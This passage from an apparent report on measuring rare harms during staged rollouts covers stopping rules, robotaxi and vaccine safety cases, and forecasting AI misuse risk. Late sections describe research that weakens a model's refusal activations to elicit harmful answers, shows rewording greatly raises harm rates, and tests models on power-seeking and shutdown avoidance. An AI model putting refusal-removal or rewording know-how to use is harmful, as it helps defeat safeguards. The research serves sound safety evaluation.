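Here m is the number of conversations in each group and ρ is the correlation between conversations in the same group. For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that a conversation is harmful if another in its group is. Dividing the exposure by the design effect gives the *effective exposure*. The table applies this to 1 million conversations with no harms, using invented values of ρ.

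| Grouping | ρ | Design effect | Effective exposure | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 10,000 users with 100 conversations each | 0.1 | 10.9 | 92,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10,000 users with 100 conversations each | 0.5 | 50.5 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 10 versions with 100,000 conversations each | 0.001 | 101 | 9,900 | 1 in 3,300 |

In the last row, the correlation is tiny, but the groups are so large that the million conversations provide less evidence about future versions than 10,000 independent conversations would.

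The developer can't estimate ρ from a stage with no harms, so it has to estimate it from more common problems or choose a cautious value. It can also count groups, such as users, instead of individual conversations. If none of 10,000 users came to harm, the upper bound is about 1 in 3,300 users, however correlated each user's conversations are. This still assumes that users are independent of one another, which would be false if one fault affected many of them.

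When the data contain some events, researchers can resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of only 82 scientific papers. It repeatedly samples 82 papers from this set with replacement and recalculates the result from all their pairs. It also varies the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate each time, so the final interval reflects both clustering and classifier error. If the data contained no harms, neither would any resample, and the method would give a misleading upper bound of zero.

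A developer needs to count both the harmful events and the people harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* records a coordinated attack once, however many victims it has. This is sensible for counting independent events, but it greatly understates the damage from a large attack.

Clustering can make a fault easier to find. If people notice and report only 1% of harms, a single harm will almost certainly go unreported, but a fault that harms 100 people has a 63% chance of producing at least one report, and a fault that harms 300 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that each victim notices and reports independently. If victims can't recognise the harm, all 300 cases may go unreported.

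## When to stop during a stage

Developers usually count the harms every day or week during a stage, and want to halt if the count gets too high. But most of the tests described so far assume a single check, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for trials comparing two equally good treatments. The last column gives the stricter significance level needed at every check to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

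| Checks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level needed at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | – |

With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had looked at results while their trial was running, but most of those who answered the question about stopping rules had none.

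If a developer tests for an excess after every harm, the chance of a false alarm rises within the first few harms. Suppose a system causes harm exactly at the benchmark rate. The first harm looks significant at the 5% level if fewer than 0.05 harms were expected by then, the second if fewer than 0.36 were expected, and the third if fewer than 0.82 were expected. The chance that at least one of the three looks significant is 11%.

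Repeated checks can also let a bad system pass. Suppose a company extends a stage after each harm until the 95% upper bound on the harm rate falls to the permitted rate. A system whose true rate equals the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing with no harms, 2.6% after one and 1.8% after two, for a total of 9.4%. If the company keeps extending the stage, the system will eventually pass.

### Sequential tests

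Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, was designed for repeated checks, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes its use in wartime quality control. It compares two possibilities: that the harm rate equals the benchmark, and that it is R times the benchmark. If c harms have occurred and the benchmark predicts μ, the score is

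c ln R − (R − 1)μ

For R = 3, each observed harm adds 1.10 to the score, and each harm expected from the benchmark subtracts 2. The developer halts if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted chance of a false halt and β is the accepted chance of missing a system that is R times worse. The developer clears the system if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 5% and β at 20%, these limits are 2.77 and −1.56. The developer would therefore halt if three harms had occurred by the time 0.26 were expected, and would clear the system if none had occurred by the time 0.78 were expected.

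The result can depend on the size of the increase being tested for. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes a childhood vaccine for which tests for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling gave opposite answers. If the true increase is 20%, the evidence favours a 20% increase over no increase, but also favours no increase over a doubling.

Martin Kulldorff solved this problem with the *maximised* test, which uses whichever value of R fits the data best. That value is c/μ, so when c is greater than μ the score becomes

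μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

The developer chooses in advance how long surveillance will last and what chance of a false halt to accept. These two choices determine the score that triggers a halt.

Alpha spending divides the 5% chance of a false halt among the checks. A developer might assign most of it to the early checks, when a halt would protect the most people. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* deals with events that investigators later remove from the count, such as a deletion that turns out to be the customer's own mistake. Harms discovered late are less of a problem, because the developer can add them at the next check without raising the chance of a false halt.

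### A stopping boundary for robotaxis

Suppose a robotaxi company plans a stage of 100 million miles and uses a benchmark of 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's overall figure. Human drivers would have 20 such crashes over that distance. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give a critical score of 3.288 for a stage of this size if the company never halts on fewer than three crashes. Solving the formula for each number of crashes gives the boundary:

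| Serious crashes | Halt if they occur within | Crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 million miles | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 0.79 |
| 5 | 6.1 million | 1.2 |
| 10 | 19.6 million | 3.9 |
| 20 | 53 million | 10.6 |
| 33 | 100 million | 20 |

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of crossing this boundary at any point in the stage. More dangerous fleets cross it sooner:

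| Fleet's crash rate | Chance of a halt | Average distance before a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the benchmark | 49% | 43 million miles |
| 2 times | 94% | 33 million |
| 3 times | Nearly 100% | 13 million |
| 10 times | Nearly 100% | 1.7 million |

A fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers would have about 7.6 serious crashes before the halt, five more than human drivers would. If the company waited until the end of the stage to test, the fleet would have about 60.

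The three-crash minimum is optional. Without it, the critical score rises to 3.628 and a single crash can trigger a halt, but only within about the first 49,000 miles, roughly the length of one of California's testing phases. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events makes the test more likely to detect a doubled rate and, on average, faster at detecting it. They consider a minimum of three to six reasonable.

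An AI developer could use the same boundary with the previous model's harm rate as the benchmark. If the previous model caused one harm per million conversations and the new one causes three, the new model will cross the boundary after 2.5 million conversations on average. ChatGPT probably has that many in less than four minutes. But if reports take a day to arrive, the model will have caused about 3,000 harms by then.

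### Bounds that are valid at any time

A sequential test only indicates whether to halt. A developer may also want an upper bound on the harm rate that stays valid no matter how often anyone checks it. *Confidence sequences* can provide this bound. They are ranges, updated during the stage, that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops them for many kinds of data.

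A simple version for rare harms starts with a spread of possible rates, chosen before the stage. The developer averages the probability of the stage's record over that spread, then divides by the probability of the same record at one particular rate, r. If r is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can rule out any rate for which it does. With an exponential spread whose average is 1/b, the ratio after n units without harm is

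b·e^(rn)/(b + n)

Setting this to 20 gives the upper bound:

r = (3.00 + ln(1 + n/b))/n

The extra logarithm allows unlimited checks but increases the miles required. For the robotaxi company, with b set to 15 million miles, showing that the fleet is better than human drivers takes 19 million miles without a serious crash instead of 15 million. With one crash, it takes 32 million instead of 24 million.

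These formulas assume a constant rate. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends the approach to rates that change over time, as they might after a software update.

### RotaShield

Vaccine regulators have used such methods for years, partly because of RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Before the vaccine's release in August 1998, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Even if the vaccine did not raise the risk of intussusception, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would occur in the vaccinated group, because it was larger. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and an advisory committee recommended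 watching for it.

By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception among vaccinated infants, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a bulletin from the CDC, the American public health agency. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. Only 11 cases had been reported in that period among infants vaccinated before June. A simple count would have raised no alarm, but reporting was incomplete, and it was suspicious that 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early studies in California and Minnesota also suggested a link, but neither was large enough to be conclusive.

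CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. More data would arrive within months, and in most of the country the next rotavirus season was four to six months away, so a pause would do little harm.

A larger study later found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, put the excess at one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, a rate that would have produced only about one extra case in the trials before release. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, after more than 500,000 infants had received it. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases.

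### Later vaccines

Regulators then required trials of more than 60,000 infants for each of the next two rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the RotaTeq trial, which had separate rules for stopping and for success.

A safety board learned after each confirmed case whether the infant had received the vaccine or a placebo. It could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccinated group had significantly more cases, such as six with the vaccine and none with the placebo. The designers made no correction for repeated checks because they preferred a false alarm to a missed danger. With only about eight cases expected, a false alarm was still unlikely. In simulations, the trial of a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of being stopped. A vaccine like RotaShield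 would have had at least an 85% chance of stopping the trial.

To succeed, the trial also needed the upper end of the 95% interval for the vaccine's relative risk to be no more than ten. If there were eight cases in total, no more than four could be in the vaccinated group. The result after 60,000 infants did not meet this limit, so the researchers enrolled another 10,000. A conventional trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants.

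Even these trials were too small to find lower risks. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the medical records of several American healthcare organisations, later monitored Rotarix using sequential analysis. HealthDay reports that this monitoring found six cases within a week of vaccination, compared with 0.72 expected. The maximised test's formula gives a score of 7.4 for these figures, far above the 3.288 in the robotaxi example. The excess was about 5 cases per 100,000 infants, so a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants would have had one or two extra cases.

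Rotarix stayed in use. Yen and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating the children born in the United States in one year prevents about 53,000 rotavirus hospitalisations by the age of five and causes 35 to 166 hospitalisations for intussusception. Crossing a statistical boundary shows that a risk is probably real, but regulators still have to weigh it against the benefits.

Many alarms also turn out to be false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten signals from the Datalink's first three years of monitoring five vaccines. One led to a change in national policy, and the other nine were spurious. The Datalink tracked five to seven outcomes for each vaccine, so if each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, luck would explain only one or two of the nine. Other causes included inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses,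 and poorly chosen comparison groups. Sequential methods correct for repeated checks but not for a bad benchmark, so a developer should expect to investigate alarms before treating them as proof of harm.

### The Cruise crash

A single event can also justify stopping if it reveals a fault. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Mission Local (2023) reports that it then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

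California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. GM Authority's *GM’s Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles* had reported that the fleet was adding more than a million miles a month, so it had probably driven around 5 million driverless miles by the time of the crash.

At the crash rates in Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers would have had one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance. The boundary above would have required a halt only at five. If this was Cruise's only serious crash, its crash count gave no reason to stop.

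The details of the Cruise robotaxi crash were a reason to stop the rollout, because every car with the same software could have made the same mistakes. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software failed to recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, then lost track of her. When the car began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that it had just run over someone, and it failed to detect her even though her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras.

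Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles (reported in Fortune, 2023). At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in 5 million miles would have been between 5% and 39%. A fleet driving as much as Waymo's does now would have had one every six months at the lower rate and about ten at the higher rate. Waiting for enough crashes to cross a statistical boundary would have let more people get hurt by a fault that engineers already knew about.

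The DMV also suspended Cruise because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) says that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. A regulator that can't trust a company's reports has good reason to stop the company's cars, regardless of how many harms have been recorded.

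The main argument against halting after one event is that it would eventually stop even a very safe fleet. A fleet ten times safer than the benchmark of 0.2 would still have an 86% chance of at least one serious crash in 100 million miles. If each crash stopped the fleet for months, people would meanwhile travel with more dangerous human drivers. Companies would also have a stronger incentive to hide or play down their crashes.

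Restarting can take much longer than stopping. A year after the crash, Cruise had resumed only limited driverless testing, and General Motors had set no date for a return to paid rides, according to Fortune (2024). Counting crashes could not have shown quickly that the update worked. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million to 300 million miles without a similar crash, or 2.5 to 25 years at a million miles a month, to rule out the recurrence rates Cruise had estimated. So engineers would have to rely mainly on recreating the crash in simulation and on test tracks.

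A halt makes most sense when an event reveals a fault that is likely to recur and that the safety case did not allow for. The response can also be narrower than a full suspension. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car could wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or that the company could keep safety drivers in the cars while the technology is still developing. Either measure might have prevented the dragging while keeping the cars on the road.

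### Stopping and expanding

Stopping requires different evidence from expanding. The table combines the robotaxi company's stopping boundary with the confidence sequence, and the company can expand only once it has shown that its fleet is better than human drivers.

| Miles so far | Halt | Continue at the same size | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 or more serious crashes | 0–4 | Not yet possible |
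| 20 million | 11 or more | 1–10 | 0 |
| 50 million | 20 or more | 3–19 | 0–2 |
| 100 million | 33 or more | 9–32 | 0–8 |

The middle column is wide because many records could come from either a safe fleet or a dangerous one. A fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers has about a 70% chance of reaching 5 million miles without triggering a halt, so a company that expands whenever no halt is triggered would often expand such a fleet.

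The two mistakes also have different consequences. Stopping a safe system delays its benefits, whereas expanding a dangerous one multiplies the harm by the growth factor. Suppose pausing an AI model for a week would be as bad for users as one harm, and a faulty version would cause 20 harms in that week. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%, so a developer can be right to pause a model that is probably safe.

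## Estimating rare harms from more than their count

A robotaxi company that has had no deaths will usually have had some less serious crashes. If it knows how many such crashes occur for each death, it can estimate its death rate long before it has driven far enough to measure that rate by counting deaths. The less serious crash is a *surrogate event*, one that happens more often and stands in for a rarer, more serious event.

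### From serious crashes to deaths

The simplest method multiplies two numbers:

death rate = rate of serious crashes × share of serious crashes that are fatal

The second number is a *severity ratio*. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities and cause about 0.011 deaths per million miles nationally, which suggests that about 1 in 19 serious crashes (5%) is fatal. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different roads.

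If a fleet's serious crashes are exactly as deadly as those of human drivers, the ratio cancels out of the comparison, and a fleet with fewer serious crashes also causes fewer deaths. Showing this takes 14 million miles without a serious crash, instead of 275 million without a death. If the fleet's serious crashes are deadlier, the requirement rises in proportion:

| Deadliness of the fleet's serious crashes, compared with human drivers' | Share that are fatal | Miles needed without a serious crash |
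|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 14 million |
| 3 times | 16% | 43 million |
| 10 times | 52% | 143 million |
| 19 times | 100% | 275 million |

In the last row, every serious crash is fatal, so using serious crashes no longer reduces the miles needed. The severity ratio substitutes for about 260 million miles that the fleet hasn't driven, but a safe fleet will have had too few serious crashes to measure its own ratio. If none of three serious crashes killed anyone, the fatal share could still be as high as 63%.

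Waymo has had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. The conclusion that its death rate is below the human rate doesn't depend much on the exact share of serious crashes that are fatal. Even if Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is at its 95% upper bound, 38% of those crashes would have to be fatal for its death rate to match the human one.

The estimate also has to include the uncertainty in the ratio. Suppose human drivers on the same roads had 400 serious crashes, of which 20, or 5%, were fatal (invented numbers). Multiplying the best estimate of Waymo's serious-crash rate by 5% gives 0.055 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo could get an upper bound by multiplying the 97.5% upper bound on its serious-crash rate by the 97.5% upper bound on the ratio. The chance that at least one of these bounds is too low is at most 5%, so the product is an upper bound with at least 95%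 confidence. It is 0.25 per 100 million miles, more than four times the best estimate but less than a quarter of the national death rate.

The ratio of deaths to injuries has to come from similar roads. Kalra and Paddock's national figures imply one death for every 71 reported injuries. Applying that ratio to the benchmark injury rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities, before the adjustment for unreported injuries, gives 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the national rate. The gap is partly because one benchmark counts people and the other counts vehicles, but injuries on city streets are probably also less likely to be fatal than those on fast roads.

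### Different routes to a death

A severity ratio can give a badly wrong estimate of deaths when a new system causes them in different ways from human drivers. In another invented example, human drivers have 95 serious collisions between vehicles, 3% of them fatal, and run over five pedestrians, 40% of whom die, for a total of about five deaths. A robotaxi fleet has only ten of the collisions but runs over 15 pedestrians. At the same fatality rates, the fleet causes about 30% more deaths despite having 75% fewer serious crashes.

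Front-to-rear crashes make up a much larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers'. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, pedestrian crashes were 4% of its injury crashes, compared with an expected 9% for human drivers. This mix probably makes Waymo's injuries less deadly than average. The greater danger is a kind of crash that human drivers almost never cause, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

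One way to reduce this problem is to estimate the risk of death for each crash separately. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* did this for Waymo's first 2.1 million autonomous miles, over which its cars had 14 crashes. Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes if the test drivers had not taken over. These 21 crashes were too few to estimate injury and death rates by counting, so the study estimated the risks from the speed changes in the crashes, using established formulas for how speed affects injury and death.

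The change in a vehicle's speed during a crash also distinguishes scrapes from dangerous impacts. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Using a ratio of deaths to all crashes would count these the same as collisions at 40 miles per hour. But even a good formula based on speed change describes only what happens once vehicles collide, and it can't account for a deadly type of crash that the fleet hasn't yet had.

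### Near misses and hard braking

Near misses are even more common. Safety researchers often express the crash rate as the number of conflicts per mile multiplied by the chance that a conflict ends in a crash. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to a proposal from 2000. It uses a standard definition of a conflict that includes crashes, emergency manoeuvres to avoid a crash, and road users passing unsafely close to each other.

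A fall in conflicts is good evidence of a fall in crashes only if the share of conflicts that end in crashes stays about the same. Hard braking shows why that share might change. A car that brakes hard often may be dangerous because it notices hazards late. But it may instead react so fast that it stops for hazards a human driver would have hit, which could make it safer than a human driver, at least if the vehicle behind can stop too. Similarly, if a fleet brakes more gently after a software update, it may be planning further ahead or it may have begun to miss hazards.

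Measuring how often near misses lead to crashes requires data on crashes. Suppose a company believes that 1 near miss in 1,000 leads to an injury crash. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 near misses without an injury crash to show that the share is no higher. A far smaller share would lead to deaths, so checking that share would take far more near misses. Near misses and hard braking are therefore useful for finding faults and noticing changes between software versions, but counting them isn't enough to establish a death rate.

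When a test driver takes over, Waymo can simulate what the car would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulation that starts from the car's position, speed and sensor data just before the takeover. Engineers then check whether the simulated car would have hit any other road users, assuming they moved as recorded. Sometimes they must also model how other people would have reacted, because a pedestrian who saw the car keep moving might have stopped. The resulting estimate of the number of crashes is easier to interpret than a number of takeovers, but it depends on that model of other people's behaviour.

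### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes caused by human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo obtained records of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They reconstructed 72 of the crashes and ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It prevented 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle still hit the car it was driving from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

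If the 52 simulations were a random sample of the fatal crashes that human drivers initiate, the upper bound on the share the software would still cause would be 5.6%. That is a lot to learn without anyone getting hurt. But it covers only part of the death rate, which is

uH + N

Here H is the human death rate, u is the share of human drivers' fatal crashes that the software would fail to prevent, and N is the rate of deaths that the software causes in new ways. The reconstructions estimate u but provide no evidence about N. Even if u were zero, a company that had no other evidence about N would still need 275 million miles without a death.

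Scanlon and colleagues also warn that the crashes may not represent those an automated system would have, and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of its effect on safety. They ran only one version of each situation. A slightly different speed or a later reaction could have changed some outcomes, particularly since many details came from police reports.

The study compared the software with the drivers who had actually crashed, some of whom may have been driving unusually badly. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder comparison, a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard, which no real driver can do. In 16 simulated conflicts from the same Chandler crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury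 by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver.

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence on its own. The software's injury risk was lower in all 16 conflicts, which strengthens the evidence, but every conflict began with another road user's mistake. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how the software reacts in emergencies, but provides little about mistakes it might make on an empty road.

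### Sampling dangerous situations more often

A simulator can also generate situations that nobody has recorded. If it copied ordinary driving exactly, it would have to simulate as many miles between crashes as real cars drive. *Importance sampling* avoids this by making dangerous situations much more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Each simulated crash counts with the weight

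w = probability of the situation in real driving / probability of the situation in the simulation

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the car seriously injures the child in 1 of 500 such cases. The true rate is then one serious injury per 50 million miles. Ordinary simulation would need 5 billion miles to produce 100 such injuries.

A developer could instead make a child run out in half of all simulated miles. In 100,000 simulated miles, this would happen 50,000 times and cause about 100 serious injuries. Each has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 0.00002, so the estimated rate is

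100 × 0.00002 / 100,000 = 1 in 50 million miles

With 100 injuries, the 95% margin of error is about 20%. The developer has achieved the same precision with 1/50,000 as much simulated driving.

The estimate depends on how often children really run out. If it happens once in 20,000 miles, the injury rate is five times the estimate, and more simulation would not reveal the mistake. So the developer has to measure the frequency on real roads. To see about 100 cases, its cars would have to drive 10 million miles, which is far easier than driving 5 billion.

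The developer saw no injuries in the other 50,000 simulated miles, which were ordinary driving, so the upper bound on the injury rate there is about 1 in 17,000 miles. To use the estimate of 1 in 50 million as the car's overall injury rate, the developer therefore has to assume that ordinary miles are almost perfectly safe. Importance sampling will probably miss a fault that appears in a situation nobody thought to include.

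*Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females* shows how much weights can change an estimate. It simulated 61,914 encounters between a car and a pedestrian, and automatic emergency braking prevented 39% of the collisions. When the researchers weighted each encounter by how common it is in Europe, the reduction in crash risk was 82%.

Other researchers have tried to build simulators that get the frequencies right from the start. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, the simulated traffic at one roundabout had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, and reproduced the mix of crash types and severities. The match is impressive, but it covers only human drivers at a single roundabout, and people may drive differently around a robotaxi.

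*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving alone can provide enough information to decide confidently that a system is ready.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

AI developers can simulate their product more easily than robotaxi developers can, because they test the same model they will release. A chatbot also provides a surrogate that a car doesn't, the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that one fixed query produces a given behaviour when a model's answer is sampled. A chatbot generates its answers partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and help once.

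In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated, for artificial sets of prompts, the probability that a model's most likely next word would be one particular rare word. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe this as the work closest to theirs, but they wanted to forecast more general behaviours, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon, at a scale larger than the test.

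Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and gets 1,000 harmless answers. Counting harms doesn't show which queries came close to producing one. To see that, the developer can compare the queries' elicitation probabilities, meaning the chance that each one produces a harmful answer, which may be 1 in 10,000 for one query and 1 in a trillion for another. A larger release will include more extreme queries, so the developer needs to estimate how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows.

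Jones and colleagues answer this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a nearly straight line once ψ is high enough:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Their forecast for the highest score among n queries is the score at which the share on the line is 1/n.

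The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test queries. For simplicity, the line runs through two points instead of being fitted to ten.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, −ln p falls by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would learn that, among 100,000 queries, at least one would probably produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

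### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each. They tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. To save computing time, they usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling thousands of answers.

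When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The next table gives the forecasts' average errors as multiples, along with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results.

| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
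|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 47-fold because the other 28% were off by well over a thousandfold on average. Most of these large errors concerned tiny probabilities, so the average gap between forecast and truth was still less than two percentage points. But thousandfold errors would matter to a developer who needs to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

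The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal ones. A 95% upper bound should be too low only 5% of the time, so even the extreme-value forecasts can serve only as best estimates. They also vary by chance because each depends on only ten scores.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key piece of dangerous information. In cases where no test query produced that information more than half the time but a query in the larger set did, the method correctly predicted this 75% of the time. In another experiment, they gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error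 of about 15%, although a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the main experiment, which drew both sets from the same 100,000 queries. It may not hold in real use, because attackers change their approach when one fails and ordinary users find new uses for a new model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small beta trial.

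They also never tested a forecast over more than about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting one day of ChatGPT use from 1,000 queries would extend the line about a millionfold. The method replaces the missing exposure with the assumption that a line through ten points continues. It is still more informative than counting. After 900 harmless answers, the rule of three allows up to 300 harms among the next 90,000, whereas the elicitation probabilities indicate whether a serious problem is likely.

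### Sampling answers from an unsafe version

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling can take thousands of answers to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

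| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would therefore have made most of these models look almost perfectly safe.

To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by partly removing a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing requests. This version gives harmful answers much more often, and they weight each one by

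w = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the unsafe version

If the original model would give a particular harmful answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 100, each appearance in the unsafe version's output counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.

The unsafe version also has to stay close to the original model, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues keep it close either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and the original model finish it. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

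The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no harm. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, and it helped most when those behaviours were rarest.

The evidence is weaker for the very low probabilities that matter most in a large release. With 10,000 ordinary answers, brute force has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues' comparison of the two methods left out requests for which brute force had found nothing. Their method sometimes gives estimates as low as 1 in 200 billion, and nobody has checked those by counting.

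Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when people ask the same thing in different words.

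Jones and colleagues forecast how risk varies across queries, but they mostly measured the chance of one fixed sentence for each topic. Angell and colleagues can estimate the chance of any harmful answer, which would give the forecasts better data. Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was a much easier test than forecasting a real release, because the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

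The method needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders often don't have. It also needs another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge misses a subtle kind of harm, it will make the estimate too low, however many answers it reads.

### Later methods

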